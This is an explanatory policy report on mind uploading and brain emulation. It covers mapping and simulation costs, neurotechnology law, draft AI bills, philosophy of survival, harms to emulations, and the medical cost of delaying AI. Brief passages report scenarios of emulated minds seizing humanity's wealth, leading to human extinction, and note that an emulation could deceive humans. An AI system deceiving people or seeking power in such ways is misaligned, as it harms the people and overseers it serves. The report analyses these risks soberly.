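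### Imaging the brain and tracing its connections

Mapping a preserved brain destroys it, because technicians cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The largest finished map covers the entire brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took a decade of work. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September.

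Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and they have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. They also recorded the mouse's brain activity while it watched video clips, so the data show both wiring and function (Princeton University, 2025). The US government began the project in 2016 as a $100 million effort (Zimmer, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that fragment, and a human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

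In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread, and would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now puts the cost at $100 million and the time at about five years. Researchers can expand brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which lets them use light microscopes, and can tag neurons with proteins that give each a distinct colour. Google's PATHFINDER program now does much of the proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that developed the tags, attributed more than 95% of the older method's cost to human proofreading, so a very large saving is plausible. But the $100 million figure is still a forecast, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

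The price of mapping a brain limits who could break the law. A mouse connectome would cost an estimated $100 million for 70 million neurons, or about $1.43 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $123 billion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, or 16 to 22 million terabytes with the best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Nobody could hide a project of that size. But the estimate for the mouse has fallen at least 70-fold since 2023, and another fall like that would bring the human map below $2 billion, which a rich enthusiast could afford.

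Existing law hardly covers such a map. Researchers generally need consent from the donor or the family to use human tissue. But British data-protection law covers only living people, and the American federal rules on research ethics define a human subject as a living individual. A dead person's connectome would have less legal protection than their shopping history had while they were alive, even though it might contain more about them than any medical record.

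The simplest ban would cap the volume of human brain that anyone may map down to single connections. A cap of one cubic centimetre would allow a sample a thousand times larger than today's largest, but less than a thousandth of a brain. It would stop almost no current research, though it would eventually hinder scientists who want to trace circuits between distant regions, perhaps to study schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease. It wouldn't slow the development of mapping methods, which improve mainly through work on flies, fish and mice. A legislature could stop that development only by shutting down connectomics altogether.

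### Recording a living brain

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each one behaves. Scientists can fill some of the gaps by recording activity in a living brain, but they have never recorded all of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best results so far are about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the neurons in a tiny worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and in human patients researchers can record only small patches. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, so they recommend learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying the result to maps of larger brains.

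This step is already the most heavily regulated. Ethics committees review experiments on people, and a company needs medical-device approval to sell a brain implant for paralysis. France, Chile and several American states have laws on neural data (Lewis Silkin, *Neurodata on the regulatory radar*, 2026). British law does not automatically put brain data in its most protected category, though a 2025 act lets a minister add it. These laws would require an uploading company to get its customers' consent, which they would presumably give.

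The rules are much weaker for implants sold to healthy people. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) finds that no country regulates them clearly. The European Union puts non-medical brain stimulators worn outside the head in its strictest risk class but has postponed a decision on implants. The United States has not yet applied its medical-device rules to non-medical devices.

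Bublitz and colleagues propose the nearest thing to a ban on part of the route to uploading. They want a moratorium on selling implanted devices for non-medical use, and a ban on such implants for children. They worry that implants could weaken attention, encourage compulsive use, and send signals into the brain that the user can't control. They would keep the moratorium until:

- researchers have developed and tested a "Mental Impact Assessment", which would screen devices for harm to thought and emotion in realistic use
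- scientists better understand the effects on individuals and society
- governments have rules in place and institutions able to enforce them
- lawmakers have settled questions such as whether a company can own an implant that has become part of somebody's body

The assessment alone could take years. Bublitz and colleagues admit that moratoria have a mixed record, but they think this one would have few downsides because they see no pressing need for the devices. They exempt medical research and development, partly because the European rules on stimulators also covered research equipment and angered neuroscientists.

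The proposed moratorium would stop a company from selling healthy customers an implant that recorded their brains for later uploading. But it would not apply to a brain preserved and mapped after death. If scientists learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, an uploading company won't need recordings from the living person, and most neurotechnology laws won't affect it.

International bodies have been more cautious. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Bublitz and colleagues report that the negotiators could not agree on whether healthy people should be able to use the technology for enhancement. The Organization of American States went further and adopted a principle that would limit cognitive enhancement to therapy.

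In March 2026 a British citizens' jury considered a ban on neurotechnology. Most of its 20 members advised against a blanket ban, fearing that it would stifle innovation and leave the UK behind. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, commissioned the jury, which met online three times and heard from specialists. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* reports that jurors preferred limits on collecting brain data from children, on using brain data for advertising or insurance decisions, and on devices that send signals into the brain. Asked what would make the technology trustworthy, they most often chose freedom of choice and control over their data. They might therefore want uploading to require consent too, but the organisers asked only about devices that companies sell now or could sell soon.

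### Modelling the brain

In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes combining an existing model of a fly's brain with an existing simulation of its body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total gets high enough. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends taste and touch signals to the appropriate neurons, lets activity spread through the network, and reads the output of a few neurons that control the body. It turns those outputs into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate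 controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

The brain model therefore steered the fly but did not generate its walking movements. The engineers set by hand how strongly the model's signals affected the body. The simulated eyes had little effect on the fly's behavior, and the model largely left out learning, hunger and hormones.

Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk proves little. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the hybrid to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that his company's fly was not a full copy either. The comparison is slightly unfair to Eon, which used neurons that biologists had already linked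 to steering and feeding, whereas Brunton's network could learn to use any signals the worm model produced. Eon's brain model is also supported by better evidence than the video. In 2024, before anyone gave the model a body, researchers simulated the taste of sugar in it, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Asimov Press.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues for a stricter standard in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It says an emulation must reproduce the activity inside the brain as well as the behaviour, and an upload must also carry an individual's own memories. Nobody has shown that Eon's fly reproduces that activity or carries such memories.

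Lawmakers writing a ban would have to choose between these standards. If they defined uploading by behaviour, the ban could cover a chatbot trained on somebody's diary, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as an example of a system that imitates a person without reproducing anything in their brain. If they defined it by internal activity, prosecutors would need a test that scientists haven't yet agreed on. Banning all detailed brain models would avoid the choice, but it would also stop researchers from using them to try out treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. At present anyone may build one, though a company that sold one for choosing patients' treatment would probably need to have it approved as a medical device.

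### Running the model

Computing power is less of an obstacle to mind uploading than data about the brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Asimov Press reports that the model ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain, and gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. A team including the Allen Institute has simulated a whole mouse cortex in much finer detail on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

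Memory is a bigger constraint than speed. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that storing the strengths of a human brain's 10^15 connections would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A top AI chip in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so a company would need about 3,500 chips just to store the connection strengths. Large AI companies already own far more than that.

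A ban on running an emulation of a particular person would be the most direct restriction, and it would interfere least with neuroscience because almost nobody is trying to run one. But the Fudan model was based, very crudely, on a particular person, and doctors use rough models of individual patients' brains to plan epilepsy surgery. The law would therefore have to define how detailed a model must be to count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A law that used this threshold would be easy to evade, because about four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A company could leave out the cerebellum, fall far below 90%, and perhaps still keep most of the person's memories and personality.

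### Would the AI bills cover an emulation?

A working emulation of a person would easily count as an AI system under ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill, because the definition depends on adaptive behaviour that developers did not fully specify. The developers of an emulated mother, for example, would not have specified what she says to her daughter, and she would keep learning after they switched her on. Eon's fly is a less obvious case because it responds to its surroundings but can't learn.

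The draft's main ban is harder to trigger, because an emulation of one ordinary person, running at normal speed, could no more overpower the state than that person could. But a thousand copies of a skilled hacker, each running at 100 times normal speed, would do 100,000 years of work in a year, which might well threaten a government. A legal emulation could therefore become illegal if its owner rented enough computers to run it faster or make more copies.

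The draft's rules on precursor skills, though meant for chatbots, would affect emulations much sooner. An emulated bookkeeper who could find her own clients and pay for her own computer time would seem to have the skill of obtaining money independently. That would not be an offence in itself, but her developers would have to take the prescribed precautions against improving that skill, which could mean stopping her from getting better at her job.

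Under the draft's ban on automated AI research, a "natural person" has to approve the aims and methods, and courts would probably not count an emulation as one. An emulated AI researcher might then be unable to legally choose her own experiments, even though the living scientist she was copied from could.

The draft's record-keeping rules for compute suppliers would cover graphics processors like Fudan's, but might not cover general-purpose supercomputers such as Fugaku or brain-inspired chips such as Loihi 2. Researchers have already run the fly connectome on Loihi 2.

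The American bill is a worse fit, because its pause depends on training compute and an emulation would get most of its structure from a brain rather than from training. Developers might still have to run the model many times to adjust it. Scaling the mouse estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues by neuron count suggests that a human model would need about 1.2 × 10^17 operations per second of brain time. If a court counted the adjustment as training, the model would reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 2.6 years of brain time. The bill's restriction on systems that can deceive humans could matter more, because any emulated adult would be able to do so.

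The penalties would be hardest to apply. If a British court convicted a company of building superintelligence and the system was an emulation, the judge could not legally spare the emulation from destruction on the ground that it might be a person.

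## Whether mind uploading would extend life, and whether it should be allowed

A ban on mind uploading would shorten lives only if people survive being uploaded. Suppose a company takes apart a dying woman's brain, builds an emulation from it and switches the emulation on. This extends her life only if the emulation is her. If the emulation feels nothing, she is dead and a program is imitating her. If it has feelings but is a new person who shares her memories, she is still dead, and a ban would have prevented that person from existing without shortening anyone's life.

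In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers treats consciousness and identity as separate questions and considers three procedures. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to record its structure. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to copy one neuron and then replace it, until no living neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it working, so both the original person and the upload exist afterwards. Optimists' best arguments concern gradual uploading, but only the destructive procedure resembles anything that laboratories can do today, even to a fly.

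### Would an upload be conscious?

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can have experiences. Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a machine with the right organisation would have experiences too. Chalmers, who is closer to the functionalists, points out that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness either, so our ignorance about how silicon could do it is no reason to rule out conscious machines.

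Chalmers's main argument is a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour can't change. His consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade or survive. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron among billions would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, he might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely insisting that roses looked as red as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that consciousness would survive. Even philosophers who reject this conclusion treat the argument as one they have to answer, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) does.

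The step about fading is the weakest. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares Chalmers's man to an Alzheimer's patient with an electronic assistant that supplies the names she has forgotten. If the assistant were good enough and she didn't know it was there, she would have no way to notice the loss. People can be wrong about their own experience, and some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But those patients walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's man would never make a mistake that revealed his loss, so these cases only partly support Agar.

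Chalmers also has to show that his argument about electronic neurons applies to a program on an ordinary computer. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which works by the same physical processes. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect. According to *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, some researchers suspect that an emulation would need brain-like hardware. If they are right, the same emulation could be conscious on one machine and not on another, and the person's family couldn't tell which by talking to it.

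In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computers can in principle have experiences. The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have them. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously, so the 90% estimate may be too high.

### Would it be the same person?

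Even a conscious upload might not be the person who died, because being exactly like someone is not enough to be them. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive.

The pessimistic argument starts from nondestructive uploading. Dave has his brain scanned, and afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body, and it seems natural that he should keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be no different. If he isn't Dave when BioDave survives, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

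An optimist can answer that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on whether someone else is still alive. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to compare the case to dividing a brain between two bodies. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the original person would be identical to neither of the two resulting people, but would have the relation that matters in survival to both. DigiDave's existence could then be as good as survival for Dave, though DigiDave and BioDave would still have to settle who owns Dave's property.

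In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he should still be Dave at the end. The surgeons could do the same thing over hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which it would become fatal. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this process. A pessimist can reply that a person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is still the same ship but that a replica built from scratch is a new one, and destructive uploading looks much more like building the replica.

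Chalmers leans towards optimism but says that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. Other philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% thought the person would die. The survey did not ask about uploading, but fewer would probably have said that a person would survive it, because uploading also replaces cells with chips.

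Asking uploads whether they had survived would not settle the question either. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic. It would therefore report that it had survived, even if it had not.

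### Agar's wager

Agar argues that this uncertainty alone makes uploading irrational. He calls his argument Searle's wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If you refuse to upload, you live whether or not Searle is right. If you upload, you get a longer life and a much more powerful mind if Searle is wrong, but you die if he is right.

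Agar first wrote as if any chance of death above zero would be reason enough not to upload. Levy (2011) objected in *Searle's Wager* that this principle would rule out far too many actions. According to a summary on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, crossing the road carries some risk of death, and so do the brain implants that Agar approves of. Agar accepted that the size of the risk matters, according to the philosopher John Danaher (2014) in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* But he thinks the risk is large, because people should take seriously the chance that intelligent opponents with the same evidence are right. Someone who is 80% confident that computers can think should accept about a 20% chance that Searle is right, and Agar considers that too high.

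Whether the risk is too great depends on what the person would give up. Agar expects medicine to extend healthy life enormously before anyone can upload. A person with 1,000 healthy years ahead and an 80% chance of surviving the procedure would need more than 1,250 years as an upload to gain any time on average. An upload might last far longer than that, but Agar adds that extra benefits matter less and less. For example, most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. He also worries that a hugely enhanced mind might stop caring about its children. Danaher replies that an upload need not become so much more intelligent, but he admits that uploading would then offer less advantage over a long biological life.

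Agar makes an exception for people with a terminal illness, who have little to lose. He thinks better medicine will make such patients rare by the time uploading exists, but as Danaher points out, that doesn't help someone who is dying before the medicine arrives. The wager is therefore weakest for the patients whose deaths people would blame on a ban.

### A patient with two years to live

Suppose a patient with two years to live can have destructive uploading today, and that a successful upload would give her 50 more years, each as good as a year of her present life. Her expected gain in years is

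(p × c × s × 50) − 2,

where p is the chance that the process produces a faithful emulation, c is the chance that a faithful emulation is conscious, and s is the chance that a conscious one is her. The 2 stands for the years she gives up.

| Her view of uploading | p | c | s | Chance that she survives | Expected gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about everything | 90% | 95% | 80% | 68.4% | +32.2 |
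| Middling | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | +6.0 |
| Doubts the technology | 10% | 80% | 40% | 3.2% | −0.4 |
| Doubts that it would be her | 50% | 80% | 5% | 2% | −1.0 |
| Certain that only living things are conscious | 90% | 0% | n/a | 0% | −2.0 |

She breaks even at a 4% chance of survival, because 4% of 50 years is the two years she has left. A healthy person with 50 years left could gain nothing from the same offer, and at the middling odds would need more than 312 years as an upload to come out ahead.

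The middling figure for p is a guess. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But there was no consensus on which features a scan would need to capture. Zanichelli and colleagues also ask whether an emulation with a generic simulated body would keep a person's personality, or would need a copy of that person's body and its chemistry.

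If she instead lives out her two years and has her brain preserved just after death, she gives up almost none of her remaining life, and at the middling odds her expected gain rises from six years to nearly eight. The main exception is a disease such as dementia, which would destroy what she wants to preserve. So for most patients, a ban on preserving brains after death would take away more expected years of life than a ban on uploading the living.

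Legislators face a different gamble from the patient's. If 1,000 patients accept the offer at the middling odds, the expected number of survivors is 160. But the questions of whether uploads are conscious and whether they are the same people probably have the same answers for every patient, so there is a 32% chance that about 500 survive and a 68% chance that none do. Regulators would withdraw a drug that killed everyone in its first trial, but they could miss the same result with uploading, because the uploads would still act as if the patients had survived. This is a good reason to keep healthy people away from destructive uploading, at least until philosophers and scientists know much more. It is a weaker reason to refuse the dying, who at these odds could gain far more than they could lose.

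### Harm to the emulations

The calculation assumes that life as an upload is worth living. A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* raises the possibility that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. Even a small chance of something much milder would change the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief runs the patient's file for a total of 10,000 years of misery. With 100 copies running at 100 times normal speed, this would take only a year. If a year of misery is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the risk subtracts ten years from her expected gain of six, leaving an expected loss of four. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that the danger of living on a system somebody else controls is more worrying for people who believe the emulation would be them.

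Emulations could also suffer before they work properly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of badly disordered processing before her mind even resembles a dream or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company tries to make her safe by deceiving her, erasing her memories and making her anxious whenever she has unwelcome thoughts. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

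Emma is fictional, and a developer who copied one brain instead of averaging thousands might need much less trial and error. Some failures still seem unavoidable, and an early emulation might be in distress without being able to report it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. In IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he suggests that if an experiment would be too painful for a living mouse, it may be too painful for an emulated one. The same caution would rule out running a half-working human emulation just to see what goes wrong, but not mapping a dead brain, which can't feel anything.

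Even a healthy emulation would have very little legal protection, because the law would treat the patient as dead and her emulation as somebody's software. In Bradley and Saad's example, a company keeps resetting Emma to a moment when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday, because that is when she does paperwork best. It also creates short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem. Nobody could legally treat an employee like this. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds deserves more attention.

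A legislature could respond by giving emulations rights before the first one runs, though copying makes this harder. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) holds that two systems with the same conscious organisation are two separate instances, just as two similar brains are not one person. If so, each copy should be protected from cruelty, but they can't all have a vote, or an emulation could win an election by copying itself. A ban would avoid these problems, but anyone who ran an emulation in secret would have even less reason to treat it well, and the emulation would have nobody to complain to.

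### Harm to everyone else

Copied workers could transform the economy very quickly. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that uploads would run the world economy while some biological humans lived on their investments. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, finds this too optimistic. In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, published in Scientific American, he expects uploads to be clever enough to take the investments too, after which humans could die out. If the uploads were unconscious, he adds, nobody would be left to enjoy the result. Baum may be too quick to treat uploads as a single group, since a copied accountant has no obvious reason to side with a copied soldier against her own grandchildren. But someone who owned a million copies of one loyal soldier or hacker would not need other uploads' help to take the investments.

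*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation needed 3,500 chips, a company with 350,000 chips could run 100 emulations. If emulation arrived after chips had become 100 times as powerful, the same number of chips could run 10,000 on the first day. A ban on running emulations could therefore make their arrival more sudden, unless governments also held back progress in computing.

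Eckersley and Sandberg also think the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks fairly safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, and open research would make it safer. But if attackers can steal it easily, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make things worse. They tentatively favoured openness in 2014. Since the AI break-ins of summer 2026, the pessimistic case has looked more likely, and publishing everything needed to run a human mind would be harder to defend.

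### Liberty and medical research

The simplest argument for permission is that people's brains are their own. Adults can already refuse treatment that would save their lives, and in some places they can choose when to die. Even if Agar's wager is sound, it shows only that uploading would be unwise, and the law allows many unwise choices. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, an advocate of brain preservation imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents, who had the technology to save themselves, chose to die. Some people who want to live longer disagree. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* calls destructive uploading "bizarrely counterproductive" and recommends repairing the body instead. When informed people disagree this much about what counts as survival, it seems reasonable to let dying patients decide for themselves.

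The argument from liberty is weaker once someone runs the emulation. If the emulation is the patient, she has accepted the risk for herself, but if it is a new person, she has accepted the risk on that person's behalf. Parents do the same when they have a child, but the law doesn't let them own or sell the child. Liberty is therefore a much better argument for a right to preserve and scan one's brain than for a company's right to run the emulation however it likes.

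Another reason to allow uploading is medical research, which could test treatments on brain models. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports the hope that emulated animals could also replace real ones in the laboratory. However, according to Gizmodo, Sandberg has pointed out that making the emulations accurate would probably require animal experiments first.

These benefits are a strong reason not to ban brain mapping or models of animals and parts of the human brain. They are a weaker reason to allow models of whole human beings, because an emulation accurate enough to test a treatment for severe depression might have to be severely depressed, and would then need the same protections as a human patient. Researchers would save money and time, but they could not assume they had avoided experimenting on people.

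### Would emulations be safer than other AI?

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that emulations would be a safer route to powerful AI, because a copied human would start with human values. Anna Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* presents emulations as a possible platform for building safe AI, though not as a stable end state. But many humans have done terrible things with power, and an emulation running at 100 times normal human speed, cut off from ordinary life, might not remain the person the developers chose.

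*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a complete human emulation would probably be worth its risks but objects to the research leading up to it. It argues that researchers would learn to reproduce parts of the brain's intelligence long before they could reproduce a whole person, and that AI companies would use those parts to build more powerful systems without the human values. If developers used machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data, the result would be even less human. The neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg disagree with the essay about how much AI companies would learn from the research. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, they think researchers could copy a brain without learning much about how its algorithms work, in which case the companies would gain little.

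Koene and Sandberg are more convincing about mapping the brain than about modelling it. A wiring diagram doesn't explain how a brain learns, and an emulation must reproduce learning to form new memories. Either way, the case for emulation as a safer alternative to conventional AI has weakened, because conventional AI has advanced much faster and emulations can't replace it if they arrive decades later. An essayist in Asimov Press began studying emulation because it might be a safer alternative, but is now less sure that it is.

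### Banning the research or regulating emulations

Baum considers whether to slow neuroscience and brain imaging now, since uploading depends on both. He concludes that their benefits, which include imaging's use in finding landmines, probably outweigh the risks in the near term, but he thinks governments may eventually have to restrict some lines of research. The strongest candidate for restriction is research on how the human brain learns, if the worry about leaks to AI companies is right. A ban on uploading would be a poor way to stop that research, because AI companies could do it without intending to upload anyone.

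Suffering, coercion and mass copying become possible only when someone runs an emulation, so a legislature could leave preservation and mapping alone, apply animal-welfare rules to emulated animals, and require a licence to run anything close to a whole human brain. The licence could limit the number of copies and their speed, and require secure storage of the file and a guardian who doesn't work for the owner. Until a government can enforce such conditions, a pause on running human emulations is easier to justify than a permanent ban, which would prevent dying patients from using the technology if it became safe.

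Caviola and Saad asked their experts about a moratorium until 2040 on creating any computer system with experiences. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the delay would cause the first such minds to arrive when more was at stake. For brain emulation, the stakes would be higher mainly because computers would be faster. A government could reduce the danger by keeping strict limits on the number of copies and their speed when the moratorium ended, then raising those limits slowly.

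## How a ban on advanced AI could delay medicine

Opponents of a ban say it would kill people by delaying medical progress. This would happen only if the law slowed the development of capable AI, the slower development of AI slowed medical discovery, and slower discovery delayed treatments that would have kept patients alive.

### Estimating the deaths

A rough estimate of the cost of delay, counted in lives, is

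deaths per day × days of delay × share of deaths avertable × chance that the law causes the delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Suppose the delay lasts a year, the delayed treatments would have prevented 10% of deaths, and there is a 20% chance that the law really causes the delay. The expected cost is

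170,000 × 365 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,241,000 lives,

or about 1.2 million. The 10% and the 20% are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either.

Doubling either figure doubles the answer, but people disagree far more about the share of deaths that could be averted, so most of the variation in the answer comes from that share. Someone who expects AI to do little more than speed up paperwork might put it at 0.1%. Bostrom's hopes imply about 90%. He supposes that rejuvenation treatments could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07% a year. Among 8.3 billion people, that would mean 5.8 million deaths a year instead of 62 million.

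| Share of deaths avertable | 5% chance that the law causes the delay | 20% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 12,400 | 49,600 |
| 1% | 31,000 | 124,000 | 496,000 |
| 10% | 310,000 | 1.2 million | 5.0 million |
| 90% | 2.8 million | 11.2 million | 44.7 million |

These deaths would be spread over several years. Suppose new treatments would have prevented 1% of deaths in their first year, 2% in their second, and so on up to 10% in their tenth and every year after. If they all arrive a year late, the share of deaths they prevent is one percentage point lower in each of those ten years, which adds up to 10% of one year's deaths. Most of the victims would die long after the politicians who passed the law had left office, and nobody could identify which people had died because of the delay.

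The estimate also counts a cure that gives a child 70 more years the same as one that gives a 90-year-old six more months, and it leaves out everyone who is ill but not dying.

### Would the law slow AI?

The estimated chance that the law causes a delay depends on the decision the estimate is for. A campaigner deciding whether to fight a bill that will probably fail should factor in the chance that it passes. A legislator deciding how to vote should assume the bill will pass, which usually makes the estimated chance of a delay much higher.

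The American bill would stop companies from training new models above its compute threshold, which would almost certainly slow them down. But the law would cause only the delay that would not have happened without it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote in Townhall that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. The heads of several large AI companies then backed a similar call from Dario Amodei. If the companies would have chosen to slow down by six months anyway, a one-year pause would add only six more.

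How long a ban would delay medicine also depends on other countries. Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes the bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI if the United States does. If he is right, Chinese laboratories would keep making medical discoveries, and American patients would eventually benefit from some of them. His argument about China therefore weakens his argument about medicine. More people would die from delayed medicine under a worldwide ban than under an American one.

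### What AI has done for medicine so far

By mid-November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Takeda (2026), the Japanese company developing it, compared it with a placebo and an existing pill, apremilast, in two large randomised trials. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30–32% on apremilast and 11–13% on the placebo. Serious adverse events were rare but more common on zasocitinib (3.0%) than on apremilast (1.5%) or the placebo (under 1%). Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

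AI's share of the credit is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, using machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 candidates, and the company's head of research objects to calling it the first AI drug. Psoriasis also rarely kills, so even a completely successful drug would prevent few deaths.

Rentosertib is a better test, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. This usually takes three to four years (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*).

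Researchers then gave 71 Chinese patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. A trial that began in September 2026 will treat 320 patients for a year each and should finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

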